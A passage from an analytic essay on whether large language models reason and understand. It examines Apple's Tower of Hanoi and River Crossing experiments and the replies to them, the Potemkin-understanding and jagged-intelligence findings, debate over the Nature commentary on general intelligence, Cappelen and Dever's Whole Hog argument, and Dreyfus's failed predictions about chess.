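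People make odd mistakes too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash that injures his son, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have given that answer even in versions where the mother had died in the crash or the surgeon was described as a man. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for measuring other systems against an inflated picture of human ability. An example is expecting nearly perfect grammar from a model while excusing people's slips.

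The comparison with Moses shows that something able to reason can still make this sort of error. But it also suggests that a model is likely to fail on altered versions of famous questions, and anyone who plans to ask it such questions should take that risk seriously.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which reports the most argued-over experiment of this kind. They tested reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to write long chains of intermediate steps, on four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another using a third, moving one disc at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the number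 of moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size. They allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and a simulator checked every move. Ordinary LLMs did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both kinds fell to roughly zero. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at about eight discs. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of steps, although they were well within the token limit. Giving them the algorithm to carry out didn't help. Claude almost always solved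 the five-disc Hanoi puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but failed a River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked generalisable reasoning beyond these thresholds.

Alex Lawsen soon posted a reply, most of which Claude Opus had written. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, made three main objections:

- Long solutions may run into limits on output, and one model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".
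- River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, so Shojaee and colleagues had marked models as failing at impossible puzzles.
- When Lawsen asked for a short program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though he admitted that he had run few trials.

*Bluesky Thread* (2025) quotes Lawsen as saying that he intended the reply as "obvious satire". That is a reason to check its arguments, which are uneven. By Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens a move, eight discs need only about 2,550 tokens, and 64,000 would be enough for 12 discs. He acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that the models stop early by choice. The request for a program changes the task, because programmers have known the algorithm for decades, and a model that can write it down has not shown that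 it can carry out 255 moves without a mistake.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested these explanations on another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. To check whether output length was to blame, they asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time and started each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight discs, so long outputs couldn't be the whole explanation. They also repeated River Crossing with only solvable puzzles. The model reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat that held four, but had most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, a puzzle with very few valid solutions. Apple's worst results had therefore depended heavily on impossible puzzles, but Claude had also failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved.

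A later experiment offers another explanation of the Hanoi failures. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a test in which models had to give the first moves of a solution for ten discs, with the discs labelled in random order so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, but the results fitted a curve on which small random errors accumulate, with no failure of reasoning. Even a small, constant chance of error at each move has a large effect:

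| Discs | Moves | Chance of no errors, if each move is 99% reliable | Chance of no errors, if each move is 99.9% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

This would explain why the algorithm didn't help, since the models' problem was carrying out the moves rather than knowing which ones to make. But a constant error rate can't fully explain the results, because a model that almost always succeeds with five discs would then usually succeed with eight, and Claude almost never did. Its moves must have become less reliable as the puzzles grew.

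Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, attribute some of the unreliability to the growing text that a model has to work from. They built a system called MAKER that asks for one move at a time and gives the model only what it needs for that move. It asks repeatedly until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other, and discards replies that show signs of trouble, such as a faulty format. If the right move has probability *p* on each try and competes with a single wrong one, it wins the vote with probability

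*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

When *p* is 99% and a move needs a lead of four votes to win, the wrong move wins about once in 96 million steps. MAKER completed a Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves without an error, using fairly small models that had no special training in reasoning. People designed the division into steps, so the achievement belongs to the whole system. Still, it is hard to maintain that LLMs can't follow the procedure when a system made of them followed it for a million moves.

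*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. Those two held up at every level of River Crossing. Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still solved the Tower of Hanoi at the fourth level of difficulty, where the other four models collapsed. Nearly all the models failed Sudoku at every level. These thresholds are already out of date because newer models have replaced the ones tested. A more lasting problem is the inference Utsho and colleagues draw from them, which assumes that genuine reasoning would decline gradually as puzzles grow, whereas pattern matching would fail abruptly. But they also approximate the chance of success as *p* raised to the number of moves, where *p* is the chance of getting each move right. Each added disc in the Tower of Hanoi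 roughly doubles the number of moves, so the formula gives an abrupt fall for any solver that sometimes slips.

People make mistakes too. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus welcomed Apple's results but conceded that many people also fail at the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs. He replied that this is why we invented computers. His reply is a good answer to the claim that a model is as reliable as a conventional program, but a poor answer to the claim that it reasons about as well as a person.

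### Correct definitions and uneven abilities

A person who can explain the sunk cost fallacy (carrying on with something only because of what one has already spent on it) can usually recognise an example, so an examiner can learn a lot from a few questions. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) reports that LLMs, by contrast, often define a concept correctly and then misapply it. The paper calls this pattern pervasive and names it after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly put up to impress Catherine the Great.

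A model's failure to apply a concept it can define is evidence against a claim that rested on the definition alone. If a bank wants a model to spot sunk cost reasoning in loan applications, a perfect textbook definition should not reassure the bank. But what we should expect on other tasks depends on why the model failed. Suppose a model says correctly that a haiku in English traditionally has lines of five, seven and five syllables, and then writes a first line with six. It may have no usable concept of a haiku, or it may have trouble counting syllables because it reads tokens, which also makes it hard to count the letters in "strawberry". Trouble with counting can't explain why a model defines the sunk cost fallacy and then misses a plain example. Mancoridis and colleagues tested models available by mid-2025, so their results are a reason to test a later model in this way, but they don't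 show how it will do.

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, generalises the point in *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review. "Jagged" describes a system that does very well on some problems and surprisingly badly on others that look similar to us.

One of Mitchell's examples is a word problem to which researchers at Apple added an irrelevant detail. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190 whatever the size of the kiwis, but a solver who tries to use every number may subtract the five smaller ones and get 185. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems with such details added.

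Mitchell also describes successes that had the wrong causes. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. An image classifier seemed good at recognising malignant skin lesions, but it had learned partly from the rulers that doctors often place beside suspicious ones. Knowing these causes, we can expect failures on new problems and on photographs of malignant lesions without a ruler.

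She concludes that whatever internal models of the world these systems have, "those internal models are not like ours". The errors support this modest conclusion. They show that a machine can have one ability but lack another that usually accompanies it in people, so a claim about one kind of task needs evidence from that kind of task. This applies to critics as well. The errors don't show that the systems lack the abilities they reliably display. Failure on the kiwi problem, for example, doesn't show that the olympiad solutions were a fluke.

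### Matching answers and new situations

Marcus, with Quattrociocchi and Capraro, made a broader argument in a 2026 reply to the *Nature* commentary that Feser and Vannacci also answered. A longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, says that artificial general intelligence (AGI) originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including new ones, and that high scores on well-known tests don't establish that a system has it. Two systems can give the same answers by different processes, then give different answers when the situation changes. The paper cites pigeons that learned to pick out photographs containing people, even among photographs they had never seen. Their success didn't show that they could reason flexibly about anything else.

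Their main evidence about LLMs comes from a 2025 *PNAS* paper by Loru and colleagues, which compared how models and people judge the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Models and people often classified the sources the same way. But where the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident verdicts, even when the material included explicit statements of uncertainty. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call this use of plausible wording in place of weighing evidence "epistemia".

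That is a serious fault in a fact-checking tool, but it doesn't quite illustrate their thesis that matching behaviour can conceal a different process. The confidence of a verdict is part of the output, so the behaviour *didn't* match. A test that scored confidence as well as classifications would have revealed the difference, and anyone can run the same test on newer models. The fault is being sure when the evidence is poor, which is a defect by any standard. Relying on different criteria than people do is not a defect in itself, and treating it as one would be mechanistic chauvinism.

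Behavioural similarity gives a good deal of insight into whether the underlying process generalises if it extends to problems that are new to the model, as in the invented example of the ten new problems. Quattrociocchi and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that behavioural similarity alone gives "no insight" into this. It is fair to ask how new a problem has to be. Grzankowski and colleagues note that a model might pass a false-belief test with the characters' names changed simply because it had seen the original, and that a critic who blames familiarity should say how much novelty would be enough. People also do better on familiar versions of a task.

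Some of their examples are already out of date. They discounted the models' proofs of open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list, partly because some of these had stayed open through obscurity rather than difficulty. That objection does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis. If its proof recombined known techniques, then recombination can achieve far more than their dismissal suggested. Their observation that models depend on people to set and check their tasks has held up better, and it applies to that proof too.

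Unfamiliar games test more directly how models handle novelty. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments in which a player must discover what to do, and at least two people without special training have solved each one. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two 2026 models went wrong. Opus 4.7 settled on a false theory of the game and held to it confidently. GPT-5.5 came up with more ideas, including correct ones, but didn't turn them into a plan. In one game it identified the mirror effect that mattered, then drifted into comparisons with Tetris, Frogger and Pong. These failures are better evidence for Quattrociocchi and colleagues than any lapse on a familiar exam, because the games test the ability these researchers say models lack. The failures are also specific enough that a later model could overcome them.

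### When a failure counts

Cappelen and Dever warn against the *performance-existence fallacy*, which is concluding that a system isn't doing something at all because it does it badly. A beginner who gets half the notes wrong is still playing the violin. Likewise, a model that makes an illegal move at step 200 of the Tower of Hanoi may have been reasoning until then, and perhaps afterwards. This is a fair reply to the claim that the error proves the model never reasoned. It doesn't help much against an objection to a capability claim, because such a claim includes a standard of performance. If someone promised a concert violinist, the wrong notes show that the promise wasn't kept, whether or not the beginner was really playing.

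It is harder to say when failure at one task should lower our expectations for others. Suppose a model with the relevant ability would fail a certain test 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, and a model without it would fail 80% of the time. One failure then multiplies the odds against the ability by eight. If an awkward format made the able model fail 60% of the time, the same failure would raise those odds by only a third. River Crossing can't be solved with six pairs and a boat for three, so failing it doesn't change the odds. Blaming the format is legitimate only if someone is willing to change it and test again. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues did this, and their results supported only one of the two explanations they tested.

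How the critic found the mistake also matters. If a model gets one simple question in a thousand wrong, someone who tries 5,000 has a better than 99% chance of finding an error to post online. Readers will learn almost nothing from the post, even though it is accurate, because they would have seen a similar one about a much better model. A critic who predicts that the model will struggle with word problems containing an irrelevant number, and then finds that it gets most of them wrong, has learned something about how it handles such problems.

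Asking a model the same question repeatedly helps to distinguish occasional slips from a consistent fault. In the Tower of Hanoi, the right move was usually the most common answer, so Meyerson and colleagues could remove the errors by voting. When the wrong answer is the most common, voting makes errors more likely. Suppose a model subtracts the five small kiwis six times out of ten and otherwise answers correctly. By the same formula, requiring a lead of three votes would cut its chance of giving the right answer from 40% to about 23%. More attempts won't correct this fault, so there are good grounds to expect that irrelevant numbers in an invoice would also mislead the model.

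## How do defenders of machine intelligence argue?

Even if a model's mistakes don't prove that it lacks understanding, its successes might be evidence that it has some. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in a *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that current LLMs have done enough to count as generally intelligent. Feser, Vannacci, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied to the commentary.

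They start from a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They then divide this into breadth, which means abilities in several fields, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, which means strong performance in those fields. They use clear cases to settle how much is enough. Human beings are generally intelligent, and a pocket calculator isn't, although it calculates better than any human.

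Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that defenders of machine intelligence don't think a generally intelligent system has to be perfect, master every kind of task, work the way a human mind does or surpass human beings. No person is perfect or can do everything, and none of us can control eight arms independently, as an octopus can.

Their evidence comes in three tiers. The first requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. Johnson mentions a test from March 2025 in which people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, much more often than they judged the human participants to be human. The second tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people make. In February 2026 the commentary placed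 the best LLMs in the first two tiers. That November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it. The proof makes it harder to exclude machines from the third tier, although Claude shares the credit.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues treat this evidence as we treat evidence about other people. We infer that someone understands from what they say and do, without looking inside their head. No single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates. Maudlin's objection applies to this inference to the best explanation, because good answers are weaker evidence of understanding when we know that engineers built the system that gives them.

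How much that objection matters depends on what "general intelligence" means. If it means only breadth and depth of ability, the test results support the conclusion directly, without any need to infer something hidden. If it means whatever lies behind those abilities, the inference is needed and Maudlin's doubts are reasonable. The commentary's definition suggests the first reading, but it also talks about inferring understanding, which suggests the second. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes a slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", and considers the question itself a bigger problem than the argument.

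### Answers to particular objections

Most of the objections the commentary discusses allege that LLMs lack something, such as a model of the world. Chen, Belkin and colleagues reply that a system counts as having a world model if it can predict how things would turn out under other conditions. By that standard, a system that can say what would happen to a candle in a sealed jar has at least part of one. But people who raise the objection usually mean an internal model, and a version of LOOK-UP with a long enough list of hypothetical questions would meet the commentary's standard without containing one. The reply works only against critics who expect a system without a world model to make wrong predictions.

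Another objection is that intelligence requires a body. The commentary calls this an anthropocentric bias that people apply only to AI. We would call an alien intelligent even if it talked to us only by radio, and communicating almost entirely through text and synthesised speech didn't make Stephen Hawking less intelligent. Two philosophers who commented on Daily Nous found this unconvincing. Daniel Story pointed out that the definition itself is anthropocentric, since it refers to the tasks humans can do. If controlling one's movements is among those tasks, the alien may be intelligent but isn't *generally* intelligent. Will Conner added that Hawking did have a body, and that the usual reason for requiring one is that general intelligence involves responding adaptively to feedback from one's surroundings.

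Limiting the claim to tasks that someone can do through a screen and keyboard would easily accommodate Story's point, and would make the claim narrower but clearer. Conner's point is about an ability, so addressing it requires a test in which the system acts, sees the result and has to adjust.

Conner also thinks it plausible that a generally intelligent system must form new goals when its situation changes. The commentary concedes that LLMs usually act only when given a task, but compares them to the Oracle of Delphi, which nobody would call unintelligent for speaking only when asked. Whether this matters depends on the job. A system that only responds to requests can answer a firm's tax questions, but it can't run a warehouse unattended over a weekend.

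The commentary replies to the objection that LLMs make things up by pointing out that people have false memories and illusions too. This shows that something intelligent can still make errors. But the reply doesn't answer a commenter who observed that a philosophy professor can say roughly where their own knowledge ends, whereas an LLM's errors are unpredictable. That complaint is about performance, and anyone can check it by comparing a model's stated confidence with its results.

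The commentary also considers the objection that children learn concepts from a few examples while LLMs need vast amounts of data. It replies that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. This is a good defence of the claim that a system can already do something, but it doesn't support the claim that the system could learn an unfamiliar job in an afternoon.

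### The Whole Hog argument

Cappelen and Dever draw a larger conclusion from more ordinary evidence. Someone asks ChatGPT what the capital of France is, and ChatGPT understands the question and answers it. They think anyone can observe this, and that much else follows:

- Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean.
- Anything that reliably answers questions on a subject knows things about it, and anything that knows things also believes them.
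- Answering is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals.
- Anything that can choose actions to reach its goals, and answers to suit questions, can reason.

Cappelen and Dever conclude that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", which they call the Whole Hog thesis. They deliberately make no claim about whether it is conscious.

Cappelen and Dever insist that they aren't functionalists. They treat answering questions as strong evidence of understanding, not as what understanding consists in. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we can reasonably conclude that he is the murderer, even though he might be innocent. In the same way, they argue, the Chinese Room shows at most that good answers could come from something that doesn't understand. This seems right as far as it goes. But detectives have solved other murders and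 know roughly how often the person holding the knife did it, whereas nobody has a set of solved cases that shows how often a machine that answers well also understands.

Cappelen and Dever argue that we can trust the observation because people are extremely good at telling what has a mind. They would put our accuracy well above 99%. We hardly ever attribute beliefs to a refrigerator or fail to attribute them to a neighbour. They admit that ELIZA fooled some people, but only briefly. In one transcript, a vice-president who didn't know he was typing to a program replied "this is ridiculous" after four of its sentences.

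But this figure comes from easy cases. A cashier who never mistakes a paper napkin for a banknote may still be bad at spotting forgeries. Cappelen and Dever consider a similar worry in a footnote. We may be detecting people, who happen to have minds, in which case our record would be little evidence that we can detect minds in other forms. They answer that we readily attribute minds to fictional creatures with very different bodies. But a story's author has usually told us that those creatures have minds. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees with Cappelen and Dever that traditional philosophy of language has built-in human-centred assumptions, but also holds that people's judgements about chatbots reflect anthropomorphising assumptions.

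Cappelen and Dever think it is a mistake to start with a theory of understanding and then check whether LLMs satisfy it. Biologists could find frogs long before they had a theory of what makes something a frog. To learn whether Nora speaks Mandarin, we ask some Mandarin speakers to talk to her. Anyone who watches a robot walk across a room knows that it can walk, and so learns that walking doesn't require muscles.

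Walking is a helpful comparison because it consists only of what the robot visibly does. "Answering a question", however, can mean two things. It can mean supplying the right information, as a railway station display does when it shows when the next train leaves. Everyone agrees that ChatGPT answers questions in this sense, but it doesn't follow that ChatGPT believes anything, any more than the display does. It can also mean understanding what someone asked and meaning what one says in reply. Anything that answers in this fuller sense has beliefs and intentions, but the sceptic disputes that ChatGPT answers this way.

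They reply to someone they call Adam, who accepts that Claude told him the capital of Spain but denies that Claude knows it. They say this makes the correct answer an unexplained fluke and leaves Adam no reason to ask Claude his next geography question. But Adam could have an excellent reason, such as Claude's long record of correct answers to similar questions. People rely on thermometers on the same basis.

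### Replies to a claimed lack

Critics often deny that an LLM has some feature because it lacks something the feature requires. Cappelen and Dever call the resulting exchange the Game of Lacks. One of their examples comes from Butlin and Viebahn, who argue that LLMs can't make assertions. They say that a speaker can assert something only if it can be sanctioned for getting it wrong, and that an LLM can't be sanctioned because nothing is good or bad for it.

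A defender can reply that a machine doesn't need what it is said to lack. The best support for this reply is an example of something that has the mental feature in question without the supposed requirement, and human beings supply many. Murray Shanahan has suggested that LLMs don't share the "form of life" that underlies mutual understanding between people. Cappelen and Dever answer that some people can't or don't live as the majority do but still think and speak. They argue more generally that anyone raising an objection to a machine's mind should first check whether it would also rule out the minds of some human beings.

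The test works well for ruling out simple requirements. If some people who have never been able to see understand language perfectly well, sight isn't necessary. The test works less well against a requirement that can be met in several ways. A critic might say that understanding needs *some* contact with the world, through sight, touch, movement or dealings with other people. People who understand language without one of these have others, whereas a text-only model may lack them all. Hawking is a poor counterexample for a related reason, since he could move and speak for years before he became ill.

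Defenders may also argue that what critics call missing is needed but present, perhaps in an unfamiliar form. Some critics say that ChatGPT has no concept of truth. Cappelen and Dever reply that on a popular philosophical account, having the concept takes little more than recognising that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, which ChatGPT can do. They also think ChatGPT aims at truth. A heart has the aim of circulating blood because natural selection favoured hearts that did so. Training likewise keeps the settings that score well, and it uses text by people who were mostly trying to say true things. But predicting text also rewards a network for reproducing common errors. Later training that rewards correct answers would be better evidence of an aim at truth.

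Cappelen and Dever once answered the complaint that a model's words aren't grounded in the world by tracing a causal chain from Paris, through the people who wrote about it, to the model's use of "Paris". Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that such chains don't make LLM outputs meaningful. Cappelen and Dever now prefer not to begin with any theory of reference, because they are far more confident that ChatGPT can talk about Paris than that any such theory is true.

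That preference leads to their boldest reply, *reversing the sceptic's argument*. Suppose the evidence suggests that Smith shot Jones, but someone objects that the murderer must have had a gun and Smith doesn't own one. If Smith has signed a confession, and the only reason to think he has no gun is that few people in the area own one, we should conclude that he has one. But if the only evidence against him is that he owed Jones money, and a careful search has found no gun, we should begin to doubt that he did it.

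Now take the claim that Claude can't really be answering questions, because answering requires understanding and Claude doesn't understand English. Let *a* be how probable it is that Claude answers questions, going only by conversations with it, and let *u* be how probable it is that Claude understands English, going only by other evidence. If answering requires understanding, we have to rule out the case in which Claude answers without understanding. Rescaling what remains gives a new probability that it understands:

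*u* / (*u* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *u*)).

If *a* is 95% and *u* is 30% (both figures are invented), the result is about 90%, and the sceptic's own premise becomes a reason to think that Claude understands. If *u* were only 1%, the result would be about 17%, and it would be more sensible to conclude that Claude doesn't really answer questions.

The reversal is therefore legitimate when the evidence for the observed feature is stronger than the evidence for the lack, as Cappelen and Dever say. But "answers" must also mean the same thing throughout the argument. The 95% must measure confidence that Claude answers questions in the sense that requires understanding, not just confidence that the right words appear on the screen.

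Cappelen and Dever welcome new claims about what answering a question requires, since each one lets them infer that Claude has another feature. They seem too optimistic, because each new requirement makes "Claude answers questions" a stronger claim, which is harder to establish from a conversation. If a philosopher proved that answering a question requires feeling pleasure, many people would become less sure that Claude answers questions, rather than conclude that it feels pleasure.

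### Modest inflationism

Grzankowski and colleagues defend a smaller claim. They use "inflationism" for the view that at least some attributions of mental states to LLMs are right, and call their own version modest. They begin with Harnad's remark that we would never need to see a lifelong pen-pal to infer that they had a mind. It would therefore be arbitrary to deny a mind to a machine that wrote equally good letters just because it was a machine. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that we should attribute a mind by default, unless there are special reasons not to.

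Defenders of machine intelligence treat ordinary usage as evidence of what our words for mental states cover, but they don't say that the public must be right about LLMs. The everyday word "plant" similarly guided botanists to a scientific category, even though kelp turned out not to belong to it.

Grzankowski and colleagues allow that LLMs may have beliefs, desires and knowledge, but are much more cautious about consciousness because it is more demanding. On an account they take from Jerry Fodor, a belief is an internal state that represents something as being so and has the effects that beliefs normally have. Suppose you tell an assistant program that Tuesday's meeting has moved to Thursday. If one internal state then leads it to change the train booking, move the reminder and warn you about a clash with lunch, that state functions as a belief. Consciousness requires the system to feel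 something, and many theorists think this takes a degree of integration and self-awareness that is hard to establish even in animals.

One objection is that Fodor's account may be wrong about human belief. Some defenders reply that it would still pick out a simpler kind of state, which they call "F-belief", and that an LLM with F-beliefs has something genuinely mental. Critics may object that this makes the attribution true by definition, but these defenders answer that F-belief is a real kind of state, not an arbitrary list of conditions.

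Calling an internal state "genuinely mental" will not persuade anyone who thinks that mental states require more. But much of this disagreement can be left unresolved, because researchers can look for the state and its effects without settling whether the label is right. Freire and colleagues report that Goddu and others deny that LLMs "know anything" in the human sense. That denial is compatible with LLMs having F-beliefs.

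### From doing the task to understanding it

With T for a task and E for understanding, the simplest argument from ability to understanding runs:

1. The system can do T.
2. Nothing can do T without E.
3. So the system has E.

The second argument uses the sceptics' own premise that some tasks require understanding. Anyone who believes that mathematical research requires understanding, and accepts that a machine has done such research, should conclude that the machine understands. Garrido-Merchán and Blanco reject the premise, so they can accept the achievement without concluding anything about understanding. Defenders of machine intelligence therefore can't argue both that a task doesn't require understanding and that success at it proves understanding.

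Functionalism can supply the premise for some tasks. If understanding a subject is defined as having certain abilities and a suitable internal organisation, then a system with both understands the subject. Essentialists will reject this definition, and they are no more obliged to accept it than functionalists are to accept that understanding requires nerve cells.

A general method with E and a general method without it may predict exactly the same scores, so even the more cautious claim that E is the best explanation of success requires some reason to think the second method is unlikely. Functionalism would provide one, and so would the assumption that whatever accompanies an ability in people also accompanies it in machines. Cappelen and Dever don't rely on functionalism, but the links they draw between answering, knowing and intending come from our experience of people, so they need something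 like that assumption.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) takes the opposite view to the *Nature* commentary. It argues that better benchmark results are no evidence that a system meets the structural requirements of general intelligence, because the benchmarks don't assess all of them. This seems too strong. If a requirement affects performance on a benchmark, a good result is at least some evidence that the system meets it. If a requirement doesn't affect performance on any task, even a better benchmark couldn't test for it.

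Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, accuses the commentary of assuming functionalism, described as the view that anything that consistently behaves as if it were intelligent is intelligent. This view is closer to what Nguyen calls behaviourism, but the criticism applies under either name. Salvaggio argues that engineers have designed LLMs to produce the signs that functionalists look for, so using the same tests to build and evaluate a system is circular.

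The charge of circularity is fair when the test is somebody's impression. Developers train models on human ratings, so a model that seems thoughtful may only have learned what people rate as thoughtful. The charge is much weaker when the result can be checked without relying on impressions. A learner driver may have practised every manoeuvre in the driving test, but passing it on an unfamiliar route is still evidence that they can drive.

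Salvaggio accepts this for programming, because code either runs or it doesn't, and a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. When an LLM passes the bar exam, though, Salvaggio would say only that it behaves as if it knows the law, and doubts even that, because legal practice requires valuing truth. The doubt is useful because an exam might miss whether a model meets that requirement. A law firm could test for it by checking whether the model cites real cases and reports precedents that hurt the client.

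The firm doesn't have to decide whether the model *knows* the law, because the evidence for a capability claim is the same whether or not the system understands. Saying that a model knows contract law is a convenient way to predict that it will handle the next contract, but the firm can predict this directly from how the model did on similar contracts. The shorthand can also mislead, because people who know contract law usually notice when a question belongs to tax law instead, and a firm that credits the model with knowledge may expect the same of the model without having tested it.

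## How have predictions about what machines cannot do turned out?

Some people who deny that machines understand have also predicted what machines will therefore fail to do. Frank's prediction about science outside mathematics is too recent to judge, but others have had years or decades to come true. A prediction tests the necessity premise only when the forecaster names a missing property, since someone can expect slow progress without believing that machines lack anything essential.

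### Dreyfus on chess

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made one of the earliest predictions about what machines cannot do in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation. He described three human abilities that he thought no digital computer could have. The first, fringe consciousness, lets people take account of things they aren't attending to, such as a ticking clock that they notice only when it stops. The second is telling the essential parts of a problem from the accidental ones, and the third is leaving a meaning vague until a decision requires more precision.

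According to Dreyfus, chess players need fringe consciousness to know where to look. A player senses that a rook is undefended, or that something interesting is happening in one corner of the board, and only then works through particular moves. Dreyfus called these two steps "zeroing in" and "counting out". He thought a computer could only count out, and chess has too many possible sequences of moves for that. The mathematician Seymour Papert, in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), took 30 as a plausible average number of legal moves in a chess position, and seven in checkers. Looking six moves ahead therefore involves 729 million sequences (30⁶) in chess, but fewer than 118,000 in checkers, which a computer already played well.

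Dreyfus put chess in the same class as go and the proof of difficult theorems. He wrote that significant progress with these "must await computers of an entirely different sort", of which the only existing prototype was the human brain. He conceded that the number of moves in chess was "only a practical objection", because a machine could in principle work through them all. But he thought a program using rules of thumb to avoid that work would eventually run into a limit in principle.

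In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play a chess program written by Richard Greenblatt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the program beat him easily. A newsletter printed the game beside a phrase from Dreyfus's paper, "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction.

Dreyfus's protest is fair about that phrase, which described the programs he knew about in 1965. But he had also written that the boundary of what computers could do was near, which is a forecast. Papert offers him two possible replies. Dreyfus could say that Greenblatt's program wasn't significant because it wasn't a world champion, but then he had no reason to call researchers deluded for hoping to match ordinary human players. Or he could admit he was wrong about chess, which would mean that his way of locating the boundary had already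 failed once.

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013) reports that Deep Blue could evaluate up to 330 million positions a second, whereas Kasparov could consider only a few dozen before choosing a move. Deep Blue won by counting out moves. Dreyfus may have described human players correctly, but he was wrong that playing so well requires zeroing in.

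Go is a more complicated case. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used neural networks to pick out promising moves before it searched, so something like zeroing in may be necessary there in practice. Dreyfus had quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's suggestion that such tasks might need a computer whose single components "do not carry out simple, easily described functions". That describes a neural network well. But AlphaGo's networks were programs running on digital computers, the kind of machine Dreyfus had ruled out.

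### The optimists of Dreyfus's time

Dreyfus predicted the following decade much more accurately than the people he criticised. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took 40 years to come true. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, who had built a program that proved theorems in geometry, wrote that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later.

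Dreyfus also checked a claim that Gelernter's program had found a proof "the greatest mathematicians of 2000 years" had missed. The theorem was that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, and Pappus had given the same proof in about AD 300.

In *AI prediction case study 2* (2013), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh judge that Dreyfus was often right in 1965, and for the right reasons. He expected optimism about AI to fade, and he saw that ambiguous language and the importance of context would cause trouble. They think his main error was to push his predictions to extremes and not foresee that researchers would develop new methods. His analysis was good evidence about the programs of 1965 and similar ones, but to extend it to every digital computer, he needed a further premise that no other method would work. He based this premise largely on how people do these tasks.

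### Hofstadter's two responses

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that programs might one day beat everyone at chess, but only if they had general intelligence. He thought such a program might refuse to play because it was bored and wanted to talk about poetry.

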